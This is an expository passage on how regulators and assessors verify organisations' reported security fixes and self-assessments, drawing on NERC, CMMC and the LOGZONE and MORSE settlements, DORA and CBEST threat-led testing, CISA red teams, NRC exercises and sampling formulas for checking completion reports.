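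A retest should begin by repeating the test that found the problem. Here that means listing who can open the drive, as the quarterly review did. Rechecking the tickets would only confirm the error. The assessor should also repeat the test under the original conditions, because a drive that can't be opened from outside the office may still be accessible from a desk inside it.

The assessor should then try close variants. The six people might have a second account, belong to a group that has access, or be able to open a copy of the same files on another drive. It helps if someone other than the person who made the fix picks the variants and keeps them secret until the test. Otherwise the fixer can prepare for exactly those routes, perhaps without meaning to.

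The assessor next checks every affected system, which can be most of the work. The six people are only the ones the review happened to catch. Supervisors may have closed tickets for other drives and other kinds of access just as carelessly, and all of these are affected too. When there are too many to check, the assessor has to draw a sample.

A fix can also cause new faults. Removing someone from a group may lock them out of a system they need in an emergency. In a 2018 case from the same notice, the computers that control physical access to the utility's sites became unstable during patching, and staff had to stabilise them before installing the remaining patches. No locks or other access controls are known to have failed. An assessor who checked only whether the patches were installed would have missed the instability.

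Finally, the assessor should check the fix again later. The utility planned to try out its new rule against closing tickets without evidence in the next quarterly review, which was sensible because the review would take place anyway. ReliabilityFirst verified the plan as complete in March 2018. Another check a year later would have been a better test of whether supervisors still asked for evidence once the violation was no longer fresh in their minds.

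A retest of this kind costs far more than reading a certification package, so doing one for every minor violation would be wasteful. It is most justified when a failed fix could do serious harm, or when the organisation has reported the same fix as complete before.

### Passing the test and leaving the cause

The most troublesome failure is a fix that makes the test pass without removing the cause, because the retest then seems to confirm the fix. The utility with the missing updates came close to this. It could have patched the 45 machines, rescanned and found nothing wrong, but the scanning tool did not cover all of its equipment. However often the utility repeated the scan, it would not have found a missing patch on a machine the tool did not cover.

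Incomplete lists create the same problem. In a second patching case in NERC's documents, the utility found an outdated version of a program on some machines. Staff had been updating the program by hand, using a list that left those machines out. The utility moved its equipment into an automatic patching tool and compared the tool's database with its official list of protected equipment. The verifier accepted that the devices were all in the database "as determined by the entity". The utility's comparison would reveal a machine that was on the official list but missing from the database, but not one missing from both.

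In another case, a utility changed the setting of a device that measures current at a circuit breaker, then calculated the device's new rating with a figure from the documentation for newer breakers at the same substation. The figure could not be confirmed for this breaker with the manufacturer or from the nameplate. SERC, the regional body, called the action flawed and increased the penalty because an earlier mitigation plan had failed to detect or prevent the new violation. An assessor who checked only that the setting had changed would have passed the fix, but asking where the figure came from might have revealed the mistake.

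Repeat violations give a rough idea of how often a fix leaves the underlying cause in place. Among the moderate and serious violations that NERC filed over five years, fewer than 16% followed an earlier violation that had a similar cause and counted against the utility. This figure includes only recurrences that somebody noticed, and a cause can also return after a fix that worked for years.

An assessor can guard against this failure by asking, before the retest, what else would go wrong if the organisation had misidentified the cause. If one forgetful expert caused the missing updates, patches that other people installed should be in place, but if the scanner was the cause, patches should also be missing on other machines it could not reach. Checking a few of those machines by hand would help to distinguish the two explanations, which rescanning the original 45 could not do.

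### When organisations call a problem closed

Outside regulated procedures like NERC's, organisations decide for themselves what counts as fixed. Vicarius, which sells software for fixing security flaws, surveyed 300 security and IT leaders for *Exposed and unfixed* (2026). They worked in the United States and Britain, at organisations with 500 to 2,000 employees. Half closed a problem only after installing the fix and confirming it with a rescan. The others accepted less, such as an unconfirmed patch, a ticket assigned to someone, or a formal decision by managers to accept the risk.

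In the same survey, 65.8% of organisations that required a rescan had a security incident in the past year involving a flaw they already knew about, compared with 89% to 93% of the groups with looser definitions, according to Help Net Security's *Companies keep getting breached by vulnerabilities they already knew about* (2026). With about 150 respondents on each side, a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

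This does not show that rescanning prevented the incidents. Vicarius gains if customers think they need better ways to confirm fixes, and the respondents were reporting on their own organisations. More importantly, the incidents could include attacks on flaws that nobody had yet tried to fix, which a rescan after the fix could not have prevented. Organisations that insist on a rescan probably also patch faster and assign clearer responsibility, which could explain much of the gap. To isolate the effect of the rescan, a study would have to follow flaws that organisations had already recorded as fixed and compare how often attackers exploited them with and without a rescan.

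## Independent rescoring of self-assessments

A regulator who checks one fix at a time doesn't learn how well an organisation protects itself overall. Organisations usually assess this themselves, and a self-assessment can reduce a hundred requirements to a single number. To find out how far to trust that number, an outsider can score the organisation against the same requirements and compare the two scores. If a company gives itself 100 and the outsider gives it 75, the gap is 25 points.

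Not all of that gap is necessarily the company's error. Suppose the company deserved 80 on the day it scored itself, then let some protections lapse and deserved only 70 by the time the outsider arrived. The outsider was a little generous and gave it 75. The 25-point gap then consists of 20 points of inflation and 10 points of decline, minus 5 points of generosity. In general:

*self-score − outside score = inflation in the self-score + decline between the two dates − generosity of the outsider*

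A regulator sees only the left-hand side. It can shrink the decline by sending the outsider soon after the self-assessment, and reduce the outsider's error by paying for a more thorough check. It should also compare the answers on each requirement, because a company that scores itself too high on one and too low on another can still get the right total.

### How US defence contractors get their scores

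The US Department of Defense has a scoring method that makes such comparisons possible. It applies to contractors that handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. These contractors must meet the 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171, which cover matters such as who can log in, how the company monitors its systems and what it does after a break-in.

Under the department's method, a contractor starts with 110 points and loses five, three or one for each requirement it has not met. It loses five points for a gap that could lead to serious exploitation of the network or theft of the information, such as failing to correct known software flaws. It loses three for a gap with a more limited effect, such as giving staff more access than their jobs need, and one for a minor gap.

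Forty-four requirements carry five points each, 14 carry three and 51 carry one. These total 313 points, so a contractor that meets none of them scores 110 − 313 = −203. The remaining requirement, a written security plan, carries no points because an assessor can't score a contractor without one.

A planned but unfinished fix earns no credit, and partial work earns credit in only two cases. The first is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A contractor that uses it only for remote and administrator logins loses three points instead of five. The second is encryption that works but lacks the required government validation. These rules leave contractors little room to report a half-finished fix as complete.

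The method also has three levels of assessment. In a "basic" assessment, the contractor scores itself, and the department has low confidence in the result. In a "medium" assessment, government assessors mainly review the contractor's security plan and ask about it. In a "high" assessment, they also examine the systems and have staff demonstrate that the protections work.

### LOGZONE and MORSE

LOGZONE, a logistics company, won two Navy contracts in 2021 and 2022 to manage inventory and support facilities for the Naval Oceanographic Command. It reported a perfect score of 110 in October 2021, but government assessors scored it at −170 in February 2024, according to the law firm Sidley's summary of the case, *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement With Defense Contractor* (2026).

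LOGZONE's perfect self-assessed score and its independent score differ by 280 of the 313 points a contractor can lose. Even if the company failed every requirement worth five or three points, it must also have failed 18 one-point requirements, so at least 76 of the 110 were unmet. A decline in security probably doesn't explain the gap, because the company would have had to abandon all those protections within 28 months.

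LOGZONE agreed in June 2026 to pay $507,144 under the False Claims Act, a law against knowingly billing the government under false pretences. It did not admit liability. The Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* describes the claims as allegations only and credits the government's rescoring with identifying the problem. Arnold & Porter's *Dramatic Difference Between Self-Reported and DIBCAC-Assessed* (2026), another law firm's note, infers that the government brought the case by itself, because the settlement papers mention no whistleblower. This makes LOGZONE unusually good evidence for rescoring, since a routine tool of oversight seems to have been enough to expose the problem. At Davis-Besse, the false reports came to light only after acid had eaten into the reactor lid.

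MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told the company that the correct score was −142 and that it had implemented only 22% of the requirements. MORSECORP left the 104 in the government's database until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena about its cybersecurity. It settled for $4.6 million in March 2025.

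An outside score protects a customer only if the customer receives it. MORSE had an outside score for eleven months before its customer, the government, did. The consultant's work was apparently sound, and the resulting score differed from the company's own by 246 points, but the consultant reported to MORSE, which decided what to do with the result.

The two cases don't show how wrong a typical self-score is, because a contractor that claimed 110 when it deserved 100 is unlikely to appear in a press release. To measure the typical error, the government would have to publish both scores for every contractor it has assessed. Neither the settlements nor *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a review by Congress's audit arm, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), includes that data. The review cites a 2019 report in which the department's inspector general found that contractors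 did not consistently meet the requirements. This suggests that the problem goes beyond two companies, but it doesn't establish how large the problem is.

*US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that contractors' average self-score reached a record high in 2026, while many doubted that their scores were accurate. Without outside scores, nobody can tell whether the rising average reflects better security or more lenient self-grading. The record figure comes from one of two industry surveys by companies that sell compliance products and services and therefore have a commercial interest in reporting such doubts.

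### Certification by an outsider

The department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 because it had been relying on contractors' own word. The programme adds few security requirements. For the most part it changes who checks the existing ones, depending on how sensitive the information is. GAO describes three levels:

| Level | Information the contractor handles | Requirements | Who assesses, and how often |
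|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public details of a government contract | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The contractor or, if the information is defence-related, an authorised private firm, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical controlled unclassified information | The same 110 plus 24 more | The department's own assessment centre, every three years |

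At every level the contractor must also affirm each year that it still meets the requirements. The private firms that do Level 2 assessments need authorisation from The Cyber AB and must pass a Level 2 assessment of their own systems by the government's centre. The contractor hires and pays the firm, which creates a potential conflict of interest.

The programme also includes a check on completed fixes. Under the federal rule governing it, a Level 2 contractor that scores at least 88 can get a conditional certificate if its remaining gaps are minor, with an exception for encryption. It then has 180 days to close them. If a private firm did the original assessment, a private firm must also confirm that the gaps are closed, but a contractor that assessed itself confirms its own fixes. The choice of assessor therefore affects the reliability of both the score and later reports that the gaps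 are closed.

The department planned to phase this in. Self-assessments became a contract condition in November 2025, and certification by private firms was due to follow on 10 November 2026. Government certification at Level 3 would have come a year later, and by November 2028 every defence contract would have required one of the three levels, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026).

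### Why the department paused it

On 13 July 2026 the department suspended the outside assessments and gave a task force 60 days to review the programme. Program offices may now require only self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2, and must remove outside certifications from contracts that already include them, according to National Law Review's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II Implementation* (2026). The 110 requirements still apply, and the government can still send its own assessors to selected contractors, as it did with LOGZONE.

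Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, blamed compliance costs, too few assessors and complicated timetables, which she said were together forcing small businesses out of defence work. Assessors are in short supply. In December 2025, GAO counted 92 authorised firms and 633 certified assessors, 290 of whom could lead an assessment. When the department wrote the rule, it estimated that about 76,600 companies would need a private assessment. At one assessment per company every three years, that is roughly 25,500 a year, or 88 for each lead assessor, which is about one every three working days. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) cites experts who put the need at thousands of assessors.

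GAO had warned about this in March. The department had no plan in case private firms could not keep up, and its officials said they could waive the requirement where necessary. GAO replied that frequent waivers could undermine the purpose of the programme. The department accepted the recommendation to plan for the shortage, but four months later it suspended the requirement for everyone.

The cost figures are harder to interpret. In 2021 the department estimated that an assessment would cost between about $4,000 and $118,000, depending on the type. Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026) reports that the federal Small Business Administration now puts the cost of compliance for some companies at close to $600,000. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company, told a congressional hearing that he had received a quote of just under $200,000.

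Lattie's quote covered preparation, the assessor's fee and any repairs the company needed to pass. The Small Business Administration's figure is also for compliance as a whole. Much of this money would therefore go toward meeting requirements that contractors already have to meet, and that many have told the government they do meet. Without an assessor, an honest company would still pay those costs, but a company that reports protections it never bought would avoid them and have a price advantage when the two bid for the same contract.

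Still, $40,000 per employee is a lot for a small firm, even if most of it goes on security. Lattie and other witnesses proposed a different remedy, better marking of sensitive information, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. They said that government offices mark too much information as sensitive, or mark it so inconsistently that suppliers protect entire sets of drawings to be safe. Lattie said the task force had concluded that better marking was the most promising way to spare companies the cost of an assessment. Fewer companies would need one, which would also help with the shortage of assessors.

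The government also doesn't need a full assessment to catch the worst cases. LOGZONE had failed to meet at least 76 of the 110 requirements, so an assessor who checked five at random would have had less than a 1% chance of finding all five in place. Such a spot check could not certify anyone, and it would usually miss a contractor with only a handful of gaps. But it would take a small fraction of the assessors' time and make reporting a false score of 110 much riskier. It might suit the pause, when the government depends on self-scores and has few people to check them.

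Supporters of outside assessment tend to have a stake in it. The Cyber AB, whose role depends on the programme, asked the task force to cut duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations but defended the use of private assessors. Redspin, which carries out assessments, surveyed contractors and found that 78% were still working towards certification or already had it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026). Only 23% of the main contractors surveyed were relaxing their demands on subcontractors. If that is representative, large companies may keep some outside assessment going without the government, perhaps because they don't trust their suppliers' self-scores or because they expect the requirement to return.

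The task force received more than 1,100 responses, and Davies said that over half of the respondents favoured the pause and some reform, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026). Their approval is not surprising, since most of those consulted were companies that the programme would have required to pay for an assessment. Davies also acknowledged that assessors had asked how the department would now prove that contractors follow the rules, and said the department did not yet have an answer.

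The department confirmed the pause in an acquisition memo on 3 September. In late October the task force outlined short- and medium-term steps for the programme, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The pause was still in force when Lattie testified on 18 November, eight days after private certification should have begun.

### Britain, Australia and South Korea

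British government departments used to report on their own cybersecurity through a yearly questionnaire. In 2023 the Cabinet Office replaced this with GovAssure. Departments still assess their critical systems against a framework from the National Cyber Security Centre, but an independent reviewer then examines the evidence and reaches a separate judgement.

The National Audit Office, which audits the government for Parliament, reported the early results in January 2025. Reviewers had assessed 58 critical systems and found significant gaps. Several basic protections were poorly developed across departments, including tracking equipment and software, monitoring for attacks and planning responses. Departments were also running at least 228 outdated "legacy" systems, and the government did not know how vulnerable these were.

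These findings describe the state of the systems and do not measure how inaccurate the old self-assessments were. Departments may have already reported many of these weaknesses in their questionnaires. GovAssure also examines systems in more detail, so it may have found some weaknesses that the questionnaire did not ask about. But the weakness in keeping track of equipment casts doubt on any self-assessment.

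Australia kept its self-assessments and had an auditor check some of them. Federal agencies report each year on whether they have implemented a set of mandatory protections. In 2021 the Australian National Audit Office published an audit of seven agencies' work on four of these: allowing only approved programs to run, patching applications, patching operating systems, and restricting administrator accounts. None of the agencies had fully implemented all four. Some had claimed to have fully implemented at least one, but the auditors found not all of these claims were accurate.

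An earlier Australian audit bears more directly on false completion reports. In 2014 the auditors found that none of seven large agencies complied with the same four protections, and the agencies promised to fix this. When the auditors returned to three of them for a report in 2017, only one, the Department of Human Services, had complied. Three agencies are too few to estimate a rate, but the example shows why an auditor should go back to check that promised fixes were made.

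South Korea began a review of self-assessments in October 2026, after a series of breaches at banks and other financial firms. It covers about 172 telecoms and internet facilities run by 111 private organisations, including the three largest mobile operators. According to the Korean broadcaster SBS, these organisations already checked themselves for weaknesses every year and sent their protection plans to the government, which followed up on whether they carried out the plans. The science ministry plans to verify the self-checks and hopes to finish as early as November, or by the end of the year at the latest.

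The ministry is concentrating on publicly accessible servers and web pages. Officials suspect that attackers breached some of the financial firms through systems like these that the firms had lost track of or managed badly. The ministry has also added questions based on the causes of those breaches, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't to review security at over 170 critical telecom, internet facilities*.

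However, the ministry planned to begin the review by collecting consent forms, details of what to inspect and completed checklists from the operators. If inspectors work only from those details, they will miss the forgotten servers that prompted the review. They could avoid this by searching the internet for addresses that belong to each operator and comparing the results with the operator's list.

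### When both scores are wrong

A gap between an organisation's own score and an outside assessor's reveals an error only where the assessor knows something that the organisation overlooked or left out. Suppose a contractor's security plan says that all its laptops are encrypted, but six are not. If the contractor and the assessor both rely on the plan, they will award the same points and the gap will be zero. A small gap is therefore reassuring only if the assessor tested the systems, though a large one is informative even if the assessor did little more than read documents, because it means that even that limited check cast doubt on the claim.

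Both scores can also leave out the same equipment. CMMC covers the systems that handle the government's information, and the contractor proposes where the boundary lies. Davies complained that the programme ignored the machines that run production lines, although the military depends on what they make. A factory could correctly score 110 and still be unable to deliver parts after an attack on its machine tools. An assessor would have no grounds to lower the score, because the requirements concern the confidentiality of information.

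"Compliance doesn't equal security," Davies said in September, arguing that the department should move away from checks at a single point in time. She is right that a score can become outdated, because a Level 2 certificate lasts three years and a contractor can replace its entire network in that time. The annual affirmation is supposed to cover the years between assessments, but it is a signed statement from the contractor, the weakest kind of evidence.

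This is an unconvincing argument for the pause, though, because a Level 2 self-assessment also lasts three years. Contractors now report a score that goes out of date just as quickly and that no outsider has checked. Continuous monitoring could be better than either kind of assessment, for example if contractors' systems automatically reported missing patches to the department. But someone would still have to check that every machine was sending reports and that the reports were accurate.

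## Testing defences by scans and simulated attacks

Scans and simulated attacks test the system itself, so the assessor does not have to trust the operator's records. A scan examines an organisation's systems from the internet, and one team can scan a thousand organisations at once. A simulated attack goes much deeper, but it takes months and tests only one organisation.

### What a scan can see from outside

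A computer connected to the internet reveals information to strangers, which may include a login page or the name of the software it runs. A scanner collects this information from every address it can link to an organisation and compares it with known weaknesses. A passive scan does not try passwords or break in, so it is unlikely to disrupt anything and doesn't need the operator's help.

In 2024 the inspector general of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used this method on drinking-water systems. The agency had relied heavily on what utilities told it. A 2018 law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to certify to the EPA that they have assessed their risks and written an emergency plan. In 2022 the inspector general found that the EPA did not review the quality of these documents. By 2024, the EPA's own inspectors had found that over 70% of the systems they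 inspected did not comply with the law.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Management Implication Report* (2024) describes a passive scan of 1,062 systems, each serving at least 50,000 people and together serving over 193 million. The scan covered more than 75,000 internet addresses and 14,400 domain names. On 8 October 2024 it found critical or high-risk weaknesses at 97 systems, which serve about 26.6 million people. Another 211 systems, serving over 82.7 million, had openly visible portals rated medium or low risk.

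The 97 systems are 9% of those scanned but serve 14% of the people, so large systems were more likely to have serious weaknesses, perhaps because they have more machines on the internet. Small systems could be worse protected, but the scan left them out. Cybersecurity Dive pointed out that the country has tens of thousands of water systems.

The scan's risk scores drew on five categories, including software flaws, email security and general upkeep. A utility might therefore score badly because of its office email while its pumps run on a separate network. A passive scan can't show whether an attacker could get from the email system to the pumps, or whether the staff would notice, so the results don't establish that an attacker could cut off water to 26.6 million people.

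A scan can also come back clean while missing equipment at addresses that nobody has linked to the utility. In July 2026 attackers changed the passwords on small computers that control water equipment, locking operators out. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems*, CISA warned that even well-run utilities might have cellular modems that were missing from their records and routine scans. The utility's staff, a supplier or an installer might have added them.

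Scans suit retesting because they cost little to repeat. But the EPA Office of Inspector General left any follow-up to the EPA and asked only to be told of any action the agency took. The report does not mention a second scan. Rescanning the 97 systems a year later could have shown how many of the weaknesses were still visible.

### A simulated attack on a European bank

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires the largest banks, stock exchanges and certain other financial firms to let testers attack them in threat-led penetration tests. These tests cover the whole organisation, including its staff, whereas an ordinary penetration test often looks for flaws in a single system. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the procedure, which closely follows TIBER-EU, a framework the European Central Bank introduced in 2018.

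The authority in charge of the tests first notifies the bank. The bank appoints a small "control team" of senior staff to manage the test and has six months to define the test's scope. The bank must list all its critical functions, such as processing payments, and explain why it wants to leave any of them out. The authority has to approve the scope, which makes it harder for the bank to keep a weak spot out of the test, although the bank still supplies the list of functions.

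An outside company then spends about four weeks studying who might attack the bank and how. It looks for leaked passwords, vulnerable software and revealing posts by employees, and uses what it finds to write attack scenarios. The head of the control team chooses at least three, which together must include attempts to interrupt a service, corrupt data and steal data.

The staff who defend the bank's systems, the "blue team", are not told about the test. Only the control team, the bank's management body, the authority and the outside companies involved may know, and they use a code name where possible. According to the regulation, staff who expect an attack would be more alert than usual, which would distort the result.

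The attack runs on live systems for at least 12 weeks. The testers, or "red team", try to reach agreed targets called flags. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that one strong outer defence doesn't leave everything behind it untested. The testers report every week, and the head of the control team can suspend the test if it endangers the bank's services.

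When the attack is over, the control team tells the defenders about it. The testers have four weeks to write their report. Within ten weeks of the attack's end, the two sides replay it, comparing what the testers did with what the defenders saw. This review can show whether an intrusion set off no alarm or set off one that nobody acted on, two problems that need different fixes.

After the authority has accepted both sides' reports, the bank has eight weeks to submit a remediation plan. For each weakness, the plan must give the cause, the proposed fix, the expected completion date and the staff responsible. If the bank uses all the time allowed, more than a year can pass between the authority's first notice and the plan.

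The authority also issues an attestation, which must state when the test took place, which critical functions it covered, how long the attack lasted and which documents the authority examined. The attestation need not state whether the testers succeeded or whether the bank has fixed anything, so a bank whose defences failed completely could still receive one.

### What British tests keep finding

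The Bank of England and Britain's other financial regulators have run a similar programme, CBEST, since 2014. It also uses outside testers, threat intelligence and secrecy. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the regulator supervises the firm's work on its remediation plan. The regulator can also request a CBEST assessment after an incident to help validate the fixes.

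The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 assessments. Testers exploited unpatched or inconsistently configured computers, weak passwords, and passwords that staff had saved in spreadsheets or shared folders. Some accounts had more access than they needed, and some help desks did little to check who was calling. Poorly tuned monitoring missed early signs of attack, and weak barriers inside networks let testers move from one system to another. The Bank counted 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment.

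Most of these weaknesses are basic. The Bank explains that quick repairs often fix the immediate vulnerability but not its cause, such as poor equipment records or weak account controls. The US utility that kept missing patches because its scanning tool covered only some of its machines had the same kind of problem.

The Bank does not publish how many of the 13 firms had each weakness, or whether any of them had previously reported it as fixed. Its findings are good evidence that the same problems occur across the financial sector, but much weaker evidence that fixes fail at individual firms, because a different set of firms could be making the same mistakes each year.

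As part of the assessments, the firms also rated how well they gather and use information about attackers, and their scores exceeded their targets in every area. These scores are compatible with the results of the simulated attacks, because a firm can know who might attack it without being able to stop them. But anyone who saw only the self-assessed scores would have had a much more favourable view of the firms' security than the testers did.

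The Bank advises firms to check that a fix works and reduces their exposure, not just that it is installed. This is sound advice, but according to the publication, it creates no new regulatory expectations.

### When the alarms work and nobody responds

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, runs its own red teams. In August 2026 it published the results of two simultaneous tests, one at an organisation in the government services sector and one at a water utility. The red teams used nearly identical methods, according to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026). They eventually gained full control of both networks. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that one organisation did not know about the breach until CISA told it afterwards.

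That organisation's monitoring tools detected suspicious activity. But ordinary business set off so many false or unimportant alerts that the analysts missed the ones that mattered, according to IT Pro's *The perfect SOC*. In one case, the analysts closed a genuine alert as a false alarm because nobody could work out who owned the server. An assessor who checked only whether the tools were installed and producing alerts would have passed this defence.

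The water utility's staff did much better, detecting the malicious software in the red team's emails as it ran and isolating each affected computer within 20 minutes. CISA's testers then had to continue as if they had already broken in, and from there they took control of the network.

Whether the utility passed depends on which defence is being judged. The headline *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated* (Starks, 2026) says that it passed, while Paganini's headline describes both organisations as fully compromised. Both are reasonable, because the utility's staff stopped the initial break-in but its internal defences did not stop an attacker who was already inside. The test would support a report that the utility had fixed its email defences, but not a report that it had secured its internal network.

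CISA (2023) describes an earlier test at an organisation with a "mature cyber posture". Staff never detected the red team, even when the testers tried to provoke a response, but requests for a second proof of identity kept the team out of one sensitive system. These cases show that capable organisations can be wrong about their defences. How common this is remains unclear, because CISA publishes only a few of its tests and presumably picks instructive ones.

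### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the regulator in the Davis-Besse case, tests physical security in a similar way. In a "force-on-force" exercise, mock attackers with laser-equipped weapons try to reach equipment that the plant needs to prevent damage to the reactor core, and the plant's guards try to stop them. Under a 2005 law, the NRC must hold these exercises at each nuclear power plant at least once every three years.

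The guards know that an exercise is coming, because the plant has to keep a separate group on duty against real attackers and nobody must mistake the mock attackers for real ones. The advance notice also gives the plant time to prepare. In 2003, before the current programme, GAO reported that plants had added guards or barriers for exercises. A plant that passes with these additions has not shown that it could stop an attack with its usual defences.

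If an exercise exposes a serious weakness, the NRC expects the plant to correct it or put temporary protection in place before the inspectors leave. This is faster than the European procedure for banks, and the speed is reasonable given the damage a successful attack on a reactor could do. The NRC reports overall results to Congress but withholds details that could help an attacker, so outsiders can't judge for themselves whether a particular plant's correction would work.

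### Whether anyone tests the fix

These programmes are better at finding weaknesses than at confirming that somebody has fixed them.

| Test | What happens after a weakness is found | Is there a retest? |
|---|---|---|
| EPA inspector general's scan | The EPA decides what action to take. | The report mentions no second scan. |
| EU threat-led test | The bank submits a remediation plan. | The detailed rules do not require one. |
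| CBEST | The firm carries out its plan under the regulator's supervision. | Firms are advised to check that fixes work, and the regulator can request a new test after an incident. |
| CISA test done at an organisation's request | The organisation receives recommendations. | The organisation can ask for another test. |
| NRC exercise | The plant corrects the weakness or adds temporary protection. | Another exercise follows within three years. |

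A later test may not check whether an earlier weakness was fixed. European banks generally undergo a new threat-led test every three years, but it may use different scenarios against different functions. If the new testers don't try the earlier attack route, the bank could pass even though the original weakness is still there.

The replay at the end of a European test usually comes too early to check the fixes. The two sides must complete it within ten weeks of the attack, and the bank's plan is due later. The authority could ask for a second, shorter replay once the bank reports that it has finished the work. The testers could repeat the route they already know and try a few variants, which should cost far less than another 12-week attack.

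Some of these retests would have to be secret. If the bank has closed a route into its network, testers can check this even if staff know they are coming. But if the fix was meant to help staff notice an intruder, warning them would spoil the test. The government organisation in CISA's test could train its analysts to investigate every alert from an unfamiliar server, and they would probably do so on the day of an announced retest. An unannounced test six months later would show whether they still did.

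### Objections to attacking live systems

Simulated attacks can cause the harm they are meant to prevent. According to the European rules, a test may crash critical systems or destroy, alter or disclose data. The rules therefore require a risk assessment, experienced and insured testers, and the removal of any malicious software at the end. But testers do not always clean up properly. In a test that CISA described in 2024, its red team got into an organisation through a hidden access tool left over from an earlier security assessment by another company, according to WaterISAC's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024).

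This danger is a stronger reason to test carefully than to avoid testing, because real attackers will not take precautions. Testers can stop once they have shown that they could reach a critical control, without operating it. At a power station or waterworks, where a mistake could injure people, they can try operating the control on a copy of the equipment instead. The result is less certain because the copy may differ from the original, but that is acceptable if it avoids shutting off a town's water.

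Advance notice is harder to eliminate. European banks learn of a test months before it begins, and even a small control team could quietly arrange some repairs. If the repairs last, customers benefit, although the authority gets too favourable a picture of how the bank normally performs. Temporary measures are worse because they improve only the test result. CISA (2024) describes assessments of federal agencies that start with a long simulated attack, without warning. A regulator could test private companies the same way if it had the legal power, but somebody at the company would still need to be able to stop a test that went wrong.

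Testers also try only a few of the possible routes. Suppose an organisation has ten routes into a critical system, two of them open, and the testers pick three at random. There is a 47% chance that all three are closed and the organisation appears secure. Good threat intelligence improves the odds by directing testers to the routes that real attackers would probably choose. Leg-ups help too, because testers who fail at the outer defences can still examine the inner ones. But a failed attack is still limited evidence of security, as is a failed attempt to get past an AI model's safeguards.

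If the testers find one of the two open routes, the organisation may close only that one and leave the other open. A remediation plan that fixes the cause avoids this. For example, if both routes are open because former employees still have working accounts, removing all those accounts closes both.

Cost limits how widely regulators can use simulated attacks. A European test requires at least three experienced testers, a separate team of outside intelligence specialists and months of work by senior staff, so the EU requires tests only at firms where the authorities consider them justified. British regulators introduced a complementary scheme, STAR-FS, in 2024 to extend threat-led testing to more firms. Scans are far cheaper, as the difference between 1,062 water systems and 13 CBEST assessments suggests. A regulator could scan every organisation regularly and save simulated attacks for those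 where a failure would do the most damage. But it should also run simulated attacks on a few that look secure from outside, because a scan would have missed the unread alerts and the unguarded internal network in CISA's tests.

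## How many reported fixes to check, and which ones

A regulator that receives 200 completion reports can rarely test all the fixes. It has to check some and draw a conclusion about the rest, and the strength of that conclusion depends on how many it checks and how it picks them.

### The chance of missing every false report

Suppose 10 of the 200 reports are false and an assessor picks reports at random. The first pick is a true report with probability 190/200. If so, 189 of the remaining 199 are true, so the next pick is true with probability 189/199, and so on. Multiplying these fractions gives the chance that the whole sample contains no false report. For N reports, of which D are false, and a sample of n:

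*chance of missing every false report = C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)*

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula divides the number of samples that contain only true reports by the number of possible samples.

An assessor usually starts from the other end, with a chance of failure they are willing to accept, β, and wants to know how many checks that requires. Nuclear inspectors face the same question when they check whether material is missing from any of a large number of containers. An approximation of the kind they use is:

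*n ≈ (1 − β^(1/D)) × (N − (D − 1)/2)*

An assessor who accepts a 5% chance of missing all 10 false reports among 200 needs 51 checks. The first bracket is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.259, and the second is 195.5. Their product is 50.6, which rounds up to 51. The exact formula also gives 51, since the chance of missing all ten is 4.9% with 51 checks and 5.2% with 50.

According to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the formula used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives a sample size within three items of the exact one in all cases relevant to nuclear safeguards. But Wendelberger (2022), in *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*, cautions that some approximations in use give too few checks, which leaves auditors with unjustified confidence. A computer can now calculate the exact number immediately, so the approximation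 is mostly useful for seeing what determines the sample size.

If ten of the 200 reported fixes are false, a sample of 51 will contain two or three of them on average, and the rest will stay recorded as completed. If the assessor finds nothing wrong, there are probably fewer than ten false reports, but there may still be some.

The calculation also assumes that the assessor recognises a false report on sight. If each check catches a false report only 70% of the time, the number needed rises from 51 to 73. The number climbs much faster when few reports are false:

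| False reports among 200 | Checks needed if every check is perfect | Checks needed if each catches 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27 | 39 |
| 10 | 51 | 73 |
| 5 | 90 | 129 |
| 2 | 155 | Not possible: checking all 200 leaves a 9% chance of missing both |
| 1 | 190 | Not possible: checking all 200 leaves a 30% chance of missing it |

When only one or two reports are false, an assessor has to check nearly every fix to be confident of finding them. If the checks are imperfect, even checking every fix is not enough, and the assessor needs better checks rather than more of them.

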